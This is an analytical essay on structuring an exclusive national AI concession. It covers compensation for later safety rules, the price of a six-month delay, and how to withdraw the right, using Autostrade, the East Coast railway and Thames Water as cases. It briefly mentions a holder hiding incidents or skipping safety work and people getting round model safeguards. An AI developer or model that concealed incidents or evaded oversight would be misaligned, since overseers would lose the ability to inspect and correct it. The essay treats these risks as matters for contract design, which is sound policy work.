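Even a written promise may not stop a state from changing a safety rule. Mississippi sold a company a 25-year right to run a lottery, then banned lotteries soon afterwards. In *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880), the Supreme Court upheld the ban, saying that "no legislature can bargain away the public health or the public morals".

Four years later the Court applied this to an exclusive right. Louisiana had given one company a 25-year monopoly on slaughterhouses in New Orleans, partly to keep animal waste out of the city. In 1879 a new state constitution abolished the monopoly. The company sued and lost in *Butchers' Union v. Crescent City* (1884), because slaughterhouses affected public health. The same constitution threatened another company's exclusive right to supply the city with gas. In *New Orleans Gas Light v. Louisiana Light* (1885),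 the Court protected the gas company, because the state could make safety rules for gas without letting in a competitor.

These decisions would allow a state to impose new safety rules on the holder of an AI concession, regardless of what the state had promised. They might not allow the state to cancel the exclusivity unless it could show that having a single supplier was itself the danger.

In the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising favourable accounting treatment, which Congress withdrew in 1989. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court accepted that Congress could change the rules but held that the government had to pay damages for breaking its contracts.

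*Mobil Oil v. United States* (2000) is a closer parallel to an AI concession because it concerned a delay. Two oil companies had paid $156 million for drilling rights off North Carolina under rules that required officials to approve an acceptable drilling plan within 30 days. Congress then barred any approval for at least 13 months while experts studied the environmental risks. The Court held that the government had broken the contract and had to return the money, even though the companies might never have got permission to drill.

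After Deepwater Horizon, the oil company Century Exploration made a similar claim about stricter rules for calculating the worst possible spill. It lost in a federal appeals court in 2014 because its lease made it subject to future safety rules issued under the main offshore drilling law, and the government had issued the new rules under that law. Mobil, by contrast, had not agreed to bear the risk of an entirely new statute. In both cases, the wording of the contract decided who paid for more caution, and a government granting an AI concession can choose that wording.

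### What a six-month delay would cost

Suppose that at the start of year three, after an accident abroad, the state orders the holder to wait six months before supplying each new model. The holder replaces its main model twice a year, so the hospitals and banks would always be about one model behind. They would keep buying, but some would buy less.

IDA's *Further Details on Compensation to SingTel and StarHub* (2000) explains how Singapore priced the early end of its duopoly. Its consultants projected each company's cash flow with and without the change, discounted both to present values and took the difference. For the AI concession, assume that the holder's sales are 1,050 million a year and its costs 1,000 million, of which 200 million rises and falls with use. If sales fell by 5 percent, it would lose 52.5 million of income and save 10 million of costs, a net loss of 42.5 million a year.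 The delay saves nothing on training, because the company trains its models for the world market. Over the remaining eight years, with a discount rate of 10 percent, the loss depends on how much less customers buy:

| Fall in sales | Yearly loss (millions) | Loss over eight years (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 17 | 91 |
| 5 percent | 42.5 | 227 |
| 10 percent | 85 | 453 |

The holder would argue for 10 percent and the state for 2 percent. Singapore's consultants thought projections beyond ten years were less reliable, even for telephones. Nobody can predict with much confidence what hospitals will want from AI in eight years, so the settlement would depend as much on bargaining as on calculation.

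What the state owes also depends on the contract. Taking the 5 percent case:

| Contract term | Result of ordering the delay |
|---|---|
| Freezing clause | The delay doesn't apply unless the holder agrees, and it can name its price |
| Compensation for every new law | The state owes about 227 million |
| Compensation only for laws aimed at the holder | The state owes nothing if the rule covers every frontier developer in the country, and up to 227 million if it covers only the holder |
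| Exemption for safety rules | The state owes nothing |

If the contract promised quick approvals and had no clause about new laws, an American court might follow *Mobil* and order the government to return what the holder had paid for the right.

Having to pay would discourage the state from acting. A government that counted all the harm would order the delay if it prevented more than 42.5 million of harm a year. One that counted only a fifth of the harm, for the reasons given in the previous section, would order it only if it prevented more than about 213 million a year.

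Paying no compensation also has a drawback, because a strict rule could then weaken the holder's reason to obey the other rules. The holder's rent was 50 million a year, and the delay would cut it to 7.5 million. If neglecting safety carried a 50 percent chance of losing the right, a holder with eight years left would need about 37 million a year in rent to make its 100 million of safety work worthwhile. Compensation would solve this only if the state paid it yearly and stopped when the holder lost the right, since the company would keep a lump sum either way.

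### What a safety exemption would have to say

Existing agreements contain useful wording for keeping safety rules open to change. One Middle Eastern infrastructure contract in Shemberg's study did not protect the investor from new laws that implemented international standards or adapted technical and security standards to scientific progress. Human rights groups criticised the contracts for BP's pipeline through Azerbaijan, Georgia and Turkey, and in 2003 the oil company signed an undertaking that health, safety and environmental standards were "dynamic" and would evolve. It also promised not to seek compensation for government action that international treaties on those subjects reasonably required.

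A clause for frontier AI would need to go somewhat further, because few international standards for it exist yet. It should say that:

- The holder must obey any later rule meant to reduce the risk of serious harm from AI, including a rule that delays, restricts or stops a model.
- This applies even if nobody foresaw the danger and even if the rule affects only the holder.
- The holder gets no payment, price rise, longer term or relief from other duties in return, and gives up any claim under an investment treaty.
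- An agency that neither uses the service nor earns money from it makes the rule and publishes its reasons.
- A court can strike down a rule that serves some other purpose, such as punishing the holder or favouring a competitor.

The last two points protect the holder and make the clause more credible to bidders, because a government might otherwise label almost any demand a safety rule. The Pentagon, for example, declared Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing to drop limits on the use of its models.

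Bidders would charge for accepting the clause. Suppose they all see an even chance of the six-month delay in year three, which would cost 42.5 million a year. The expected cost, valued at the time of the award, is about 94 million. If the state fixes the price to customers and sells the right for an upfront payment, the most a bidder with costs of 1,000 million would offer falls from about 307 million to 213 million. If companies compete on price instead, their bids rise by about 15 million a year, or 1.5 percent.

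Promising compensation would cost the state the same amount on average, because it would collect the extra 94 million at the award and then have an even chance of owing 227 million two years later. The timing affects safety, though. With the exemption, the government gives up the 94 million before anyone knows whether a danger will appear, and in return it is free to act later. With compensation, a later government has to find 227 million while it is deciding whether to be careful.

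The exemption might cost more than calculated here. Companies dislike open-ended risks, so they may add a margin for them, and some might not bid at all. The winner may also be the company that thinks a delay least likely.

The state can partly offset the holder's lost rent by setting a higher price at the start. At about 1,082 million a year instead of 1,050 million, the holder would still earn about 37 million a year after the delay. Bidders would pay more upfront for the larger margin, and the state could use that money to reduce what the hospitals pay.

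## Withdrawing the right after a failure

The most a holder can lose by breaking a safety rule is the right itself. To take the right away, a government has to prove that the holder broke the contract, afford whatever it then owes, and have someone who can run the service the next day. If it can't do all three, the holder has little reason to believe the threat of withdrawal.

Suppose the government has an 80 percent chance each of detecting and proving neglect, being able to pay for a removal, and having a successor ready. If these are independent, the chances multiply, and a careless holder loses its right about half the time. If the chance of having a successor is only 8 percent, the holder loses it about one time in twenty. By the rent condition, protecting 100 million of safety work over ten years would then take about 325 million a year of rent instead of 33 million.

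### What a contract can provide

Termination ends a concession before its term is up. Under most contracts, the state must compensate the holder if it ends the concession for its own reasons, but pays less or nothing if the holder has defaulted. A step-in right lets the state run the service temporarily without ending the contract, usually with the holder's own equipment and staff. Banks that have lent to the holder often have a step-in right too, so that they can bring in a better manager before the state cancels the contract whose revenue repays their loans.

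An operator of last resort is an organisation, usually a public one, that takes over when a private company fails. A performance bond is a promise by a bank or insurer to pay the state a fixed sum if the concession holder doesn't do what it agreed to do. If the bond is payable on demand, the state gets the money first and the holder has to go to court to recover it.

Bonds are most useful in the last year of a concession, when the holder has no future rent to protect. A bond that extends slightly past the end of the concession still gives the holder something to lose. If neglect carries a 50 percent chance of forfeiting the bond, a bond of 200 million is enough to deter the holder from skipping 100 million of safety work. At 5 percent, the bond would have to be 2,000 million, or two years of the holder's costs, and few bidders could find a bank to guarantee that. Bidders would also charge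 more if they feared the government might call the bond for political reasons.

### The bridge in Genoa

On 14 August 2018 a 200-metre stretch of the Morandi bridge in Genoa fell during a rainstorm and killed 43 people. Autostrade per l'Italia ran the road, along with about 3,000 kilometres of other motorways, under a concession lasting until 2038. Within days the Italian government announced that it would revoke the concession, but it never did.

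If the state ended Autostrade's contract early, even for a serious breach by the company, it had to pay Autostrade the present value of the profits expected until 2038, minus a 10 percent penalty. Estimates of this payment at the time were around 23 billion euros.

The same clause would make the threat of withdrawal almost worthless in the AI concession. With five years left and 50 million of rent a year, the right is worth about 190 million to the holder at a discount rate of 10 percent. If the state withdrew the right for neglect, it would have to pay the holder about 171 million. The holder would lose only 19 million, while skipping one year of safety work would save it 100 million.

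In December 2019 the Italian government decreed that, after a serious breach, a motorway company would get as compensation only the cost of what it had built, less depreciation. Press estimates put this at about 7 billion euros for Autostrade. The decree also allowed the state road company, Anas, to run the roads in the meantime. Autostrade replied that the decree broke its contract, and years of litigation looked likely.

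The two sides settled in July 2020. Autostrade agreed to provide 3.4 billion euros of compensation, drop its lawsuits and accept a termination clause in line with the decree. Its parent company, Atlantia, agreed to give up control. In May 2022 a group led by the state-controlled lender Cassa Depositi e Prestiti, with the investment firms Blackstone and Macquarie, bought Atlantia's 88 percent of Autostrade for about 8.2 billion euros. *Verdicts awaited in trial over Italy's Genoa bridge collapse* (Parodi, 2026) describes the sale as the end of the dispute that the disaster had started between the government and Atlantia, which the Benetton family controlled.

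The owners of a company whose bridge collapsed and killed 43 people therefore left with billions of euros, though their shares had lost much of their value. In 2017 outside investors had bought shares at a price that valued all of Autostrade at 14.8 billion euros, and the 2022 price valued it at about 9.3 billion. The pandemic probably explains part of the fall because it reduced traffic, but the threat of revocation seems to have cost the owners a large sum even though the state never carried it out.

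Atlantia controlled the motorways for almost four years after the collapse. In December 2019 part of a ceiling fell in an Autostrade tunnel near Genoa, without injuring anyone. It is too early to say whether the new owners have made the roads safer, because bridge collapses are so rare that a few years without one prove little.

Proving who was at fault took twice as long as the sale. On 16 July 2026, a court in Genoa convicted 32 of 57 defendants and found that the collapse had been "foreseeable and preventable" (Barry and Hendrie, *The ex-CEO of Italian highway operator and 31 others convicted*, 2026). It sentenced Giovanni Castellucci, Autostrade's former chief executive, to 12 years in prison, and his lawyers said they would appeal. He was already serving six years over a 2013 coach crash on another motorway (Xinhua, *Former Italian highway company CEO sentenced to 12 years*, 2026). A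 ten-year AI concession that started on the day of the collapse would have had only two years left at the verdict.

The court also found that some officials at the transport ministry had failed to supervise Autostrade's safety monitoring. Such failures often make a breach harder to prove, because the company can answer that the state's inspectors raised no objection. Autostrade and its engineering subsidiary avoided trial by paying about 30 million euros in a settlement that also spared them possible exclusion from public contracts. By the time of the verdict, exclusion would have punished a company that a state lender controlled.

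### The railway that changed hands overnight

Removal was much easier on Britain's East Coast railway, which runs from London to Edinburgh. Private companies paid the government a yearly premium for franchises to run its long-distance trains. Three of them gave up their franchises early: GNER in 2007, National Express in 2009 and Virgin Trains East Coast in 2018. The state ran the trains from 2009 to 2015 and, according to The Independent, did so successfully.

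Virgin Trains East Coast, 90 percent owned by the transport group Stagecoach, had promised premiums of about £3.3 billion by 2023, according to Railnews (2018). The Transport Committee, in *Stagecoach, Virgin and Department must share responsibility for East Coast*, blamed over-optimistic forecasts and said that unrealistic figures in the government's invitation to bid had encouraged them. The company had paid about £800 million when it used up the £165 million its owners had guaranteed. It defaulted at the end of January 2018. The government's operator of last resort took over on 24 June as London North Eastern Railway (LNER), according to Modern Railways' *Transport Committee report blames Stagecoach for franchise failure*.

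The government had no trouble proving a default over money. It owed no compensation, and the owners lost the £165 million guarantee and a £21 million performance bond, £186 million in total, according to the Department for Transport's *Short term intercity east coast train operator 2018* (2018). A successor could start overnight because a British train company owns very little. A public body owns the track, leasing firms own the trains, and the staff move to the new employer by law. Even so, the transport secretary considered giving the same company a new short contract and called the choice "very finely balanced", as Railnews reported.

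The guarantee also limited what the owners could lose. They had promised about £2.5 billion more in premiums, but leaving cost them £186 million, although the state recovered part of the difference by collecting the fares itself. An AI developer could limit its losses in the same way by signing the concession through a local subsidiary and letting the subsidiary fail. A government would therefore want the parent company to guarantee the safety work without such a low limit.

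The state's record on the East Coast line is good, but not clearly better than the private one. In 2009 it avoided disruption to passengers and protected taxpayers, according to the National Audit Office's *The InterCity East Coast passenger rail franchise*. Virgin Trains East Coast paid the government about 20 percent more every four weeks than the public operator had, but in later years and with higher fares. Its passengers were among the most satisfied on long-distance routes. Ministers meant LNER to last only until a partnership with a private company began in 2020, but the partnership never started. Under a law passed in November 2024, other passenger services also move to public operators as their private contracts end, starting with South Western Railway in May 2025.

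Another rail company kept its contract because the government couldn't prove a breach. Govia Thameslink Railway ran a very unreliable service, and in early 2017 officials considered cancelling its contract. But strikes had caused some of the disruption, and the company could argue that these were outside its control. According to Railnews, officials found only slim legal grounds for cancelling, and the company paid a £12.4 million penalty instead.

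### A water company too fragile to fine

Thames Water serves about 16 million people in and around London, who cannot buy their water from anyone else. Its licence has no end date, and the government would have to give 25 years' notice to end it without cause. If the company becomes insolvent or fails in its basic duties, the High Court can put it into special administration. An administrator then runs the service until a buyer is found, much as a state would under a step-in right. No British water company has yet been put into special administration.

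In May 2025 Ofwat, the water regulator, fined Thames Water £104.5 million over its sewage business and £18.2 million over dividends. Ofwat (2025) later agreed to a payment plan, and the company paid 20 percent, or £24.5 million, that autumn. According to Thames Water's *Investigations update*, the rest is due after a financial restructuring, after the company leaves special administration or in March 2030, whichever comes first. The fines were small compared with its debts. An MP quoted in Westminster Brief's *Future of Thames Water* said the company had paid £338 million in interest in six months. At that rate, the two fines together equalled a little over two months' interest.

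Even a deserved fine can look pointless to a regulator who fears it will push the company into collapse. Armstrong (2026), in *Burnham risks £2bn bill in Thames Water special administration*, put the possible cost of a takeover to taxpayers at £2 billion. If a £100 million fine raised the chance of collapse by 5 percentage points, it would add £100 million to the public's expected bill, as much as the fine itself. A later sale of the company might recover some of the money, but a regulator can't count on that.

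UK Parliament's *Reject Thames Water investors* (2026) summarises a report by the Commons environment committee, which described a "doom loop" in which fines leave a failing company with less money to improve, so it fails again and incurs more fines. Thames Water would probably accumulate over £900 million in penalties in five years. The creditors who wanted to take over the company asked for relief from fines in return for new money, which the MPs opposed as a reward for failure.

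The committee wanted special administration to be a credible threat. But the law is vague about how badly a company must perform to trigger it, so a minister who acted on performance alone would risk losing in court. Insolvency is a clearer test, but it hasn't happened because the creditors keep supporting the company. *Andy Burnham looks at changing insolvency laws* (Mahmood, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that officials also believed an administrator must get the best return for creditors, which would make public ownership expensive.

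Good Law Project's *Thames Water* (2026) disputes both points. It argues that Thames has been in breach of its licence for more than two years, that Ofwat could make the company insolvent just by rejecting its recovery plan, and that the law puts the service ahead of the creditors. Good Law Project is a campaign group arguing a case, and the MPs were less confident about the law. Whoever is right, the disagreement weakens the threat, because investors know that an attempt to remove them would probably start with a lawsuit.

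The threat had also lost its effect on the original owners. The largest shareholders had written their stake down to zero and withdrawn from the board, so they had no future profit to protect. That left the creditors, who have billions at risk and a strong interest in avoiding administration.

In July 2026 Armstrong reported that Andy Burnham, the incoming prime minister, was set to choose special administration for Thames Water. The government had shelved the idea by mid-November, according to Mortimer's *Zack Polanski Attacks Labour’s Water Industry Links* (2026). On 1 December the company's board recommended an improved offer from its senior creditors. The creditors would put in £3.5 billion of equity, write off £6.4 billion of debt and give the government a golden share, which carries a veto over matters such as changes of control (Reuters, *Thames Water’s creditors offer $4.58 billion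 in equity in rescue bid*, 2026).

Wraight (2026) reported in *Thames Water board recommends L&VW recapitalisation to Ofwat* that the new owners would pay all outstanding fines without charging customers. They would take no dividend until Thames left Ofwat's special supervision, probably not before April 2035, or returned to the stock market. An AI contract could also delay profit until the company had improved, which works rather like a bond. But the offer also depended on changes to the limits Ofwat had set for 2025 to 2030, so the state might still have to loosen its terms to avoid a collapse. Ofwat was still reviewing the offer on 3 December. EconoTimes reported in *Thames Water Pre-Tax Profit Falls to £156 Million as Debt Climbs* (2026) that leaks and supply failures had risen during the country's hottest summer on record.

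| | Autostrade | East Coast, 2018 | Thames Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state recovered | 3.4 billion euros in compensation and a better contract | £186 million from the owners | £24.5 million of £122.7 million in fines |
| What it paid | A state-led group paid 8.2 billion euros for the shares | No compensation | Nothing yet, but perhaps £2 billion in an administration |
| Time to remove the owners | 3 years and 9 months | Under 5 months from default | No removal more than 2 years after special supervision began |
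| Safety or service afterwards | Too early to judge | Good before and after | More leaks and supply failures in summer 2026 |

In the British cases, whether a company was removed depended on its finances. The government replaced a train company that could not meet its payments, even though its passengers were satisfied, and kept an unreliable train company and a polluting water company that were still solvent. A careless holder of an AI concession would easily pass a financial test. In the running example, skipping 100 million of safety work would triple its yearly profit, from 50 million to 150 million.

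### Proof and compensation in an AI contract

An AI concession would need to list safety failures that justify termination even if the holder is financially healthy. The list can include only failures that a court can check, such as refusing access to inspectors, hiding a known incident or releasing a model before its review ends. It has to leave out poor alignment for now, because courts cannot yet check for it.

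The state could also reserve the right to step in for up to 60 days on reasonable suspicion of a breach. Its engineers would decide which version of the model ran and who could use it, and could return the hospitals to an earlier version. Customers would go on paying for the service. If an arbitrator later found no breach, the state would owe the holder its lost profit, about 8 million at a rent of 50 million a year, which a cautious government could afford to risk.

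If the state ends a concession because of a breach, it should pay the holder only for equipment it takes over. If the holder spent 300 million at the start of a ten-year concession and five years remain, straight-line depreciation leaves at most 150 million to pay. Moving the hospitals and banks to a new supplier would cost 500 million, so the cost of switching is a larger obstacle to ending the concession than the payment to the holder.

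### What a successor would have to take over

A new train operator needs the same trains, track and staff as the old one. For AI, the equivalent list is harder to secure:

| What the successor needs | How the contract could provide it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the software that runs them and the safety filters around them | A tested copy of every version in use | The holder may refuse, or the copy may be incomplete |
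| Computing capacity | A right to take over the local data centre or its lease | The software may run only on the holder's chips |
| Engineers | An obligation to let local staff transfer | The people who trained the model work elsewhere |
| Monitoring logs | A continuous copy of incident and misuse records | The logs contain patients' data, so few people may see them |
| Legal rights | A licence to run and modify the model after termination | The holder's home government may forbid it |

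The right to modify the model is as important as the right to run it. People keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards, and an operator that can't change the model or its filters can't fix the weaknesses as they accumulate. A successor also needs the logs to know which attacks the holder had already seen.

### Escrow, a second supplier or a public team

Software buyers have long used escrow, in which a neutral third party keeps a copy of a program and releases it if the supplier goes bankrupt or breaks its contract. The holder of an AI concession could deposit each model's weights before hospitals began to use it. Somebody would have to test regularly that the deposited weights worked, and thieves would have another copy to steal.

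Developers might refuse. A model earns money around the world, and few companies would risk that income for 50 million a year from one country. They might accept a copy that ran only on locked hardware, which the state could switch on but not read. That would keep the service going but make the model much harder to modify.

A funded second supplier doesn't need anyone else's weights, because it has its own current models, engineers and legal rights. The main problem with this arrangement, priced earlier at 30 million a year, is its small scale. If the second supplier served five hospitals out of a hundred, it would need about twenty times as much computing capacity to serve all of them, so the contract would have to reserve some capacity and specify which hospitals get it first.

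A public team would be the closest equivalent to LNER. Fifty engineers at 300,000 each would cost 15 million a year, excluding computers. They could run an open-weight model from the first day without the holder's cooperation. A team that waited years for a disaster would lose its skills and its best people, so it should run a live service all the time, such as one for the tax office. Its engineers would probably also make better inspectors. But they couldn't train a frontier model, so for demanding work they could only fill in until a new supplier took over.

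The second supplier is the strongest single choice because its models will keep improving, and a public team would cover the first weeks after a withdrawal. Together they would cost about 45 million a year, or 4.5 percent of the holder's costs. If they raised the chance of a ready successor from 8 to 80 percent, they would cut the rent needed to keep the holder careful by about 290 million a year.

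### How quickly the state's copy would age

By a rough calculation, open-weight models would overtake the state's copy of the weights before the state finished moving to a new supplier. Suppose open-weight models are six months behind the frontier and the holder releases a new model every six months. A copy taken at a random moment would be three months old on average, so anyone could download an equally good model within another three months. The Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude, even with rivals ready.

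Keeping the old model running would still spare hospitals a sudden change, though it would do little for the defenders of a power grid. Hospitals would have tested their procedures with that particular model, and an equally able replacement would behave differently in small ways that staff would have to learn.

The holder can exploit the state's dependence without switching anything off, by letting it keep the old model and withholding the next one. If the government has only a copy in escrow, that copy falls further behind every month, which weakens the threat to withdraw the right. As at the Pentagon, the threat depends on another developer having a comparable model. It is therefore weakest just after the holder releases a model that no rival can match, which is also when officials know least about what the model can do.

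A smaller penalty might be more credible. The contract could end the holder's exclusivity after a proven safety breach but leave its service in place. The hospitals would keep running, and the state would owe no compensation and wouldn't need a successor the next day. Rivals could then compete for the holder's customers. The holder would lose its 50 million of rent gradually, because customers who have built their work around one model are slow to move. But a government reluctant to spend 500 million on replacing the holder over one hidden incident would have much less reason to hesitate over letting another company in.
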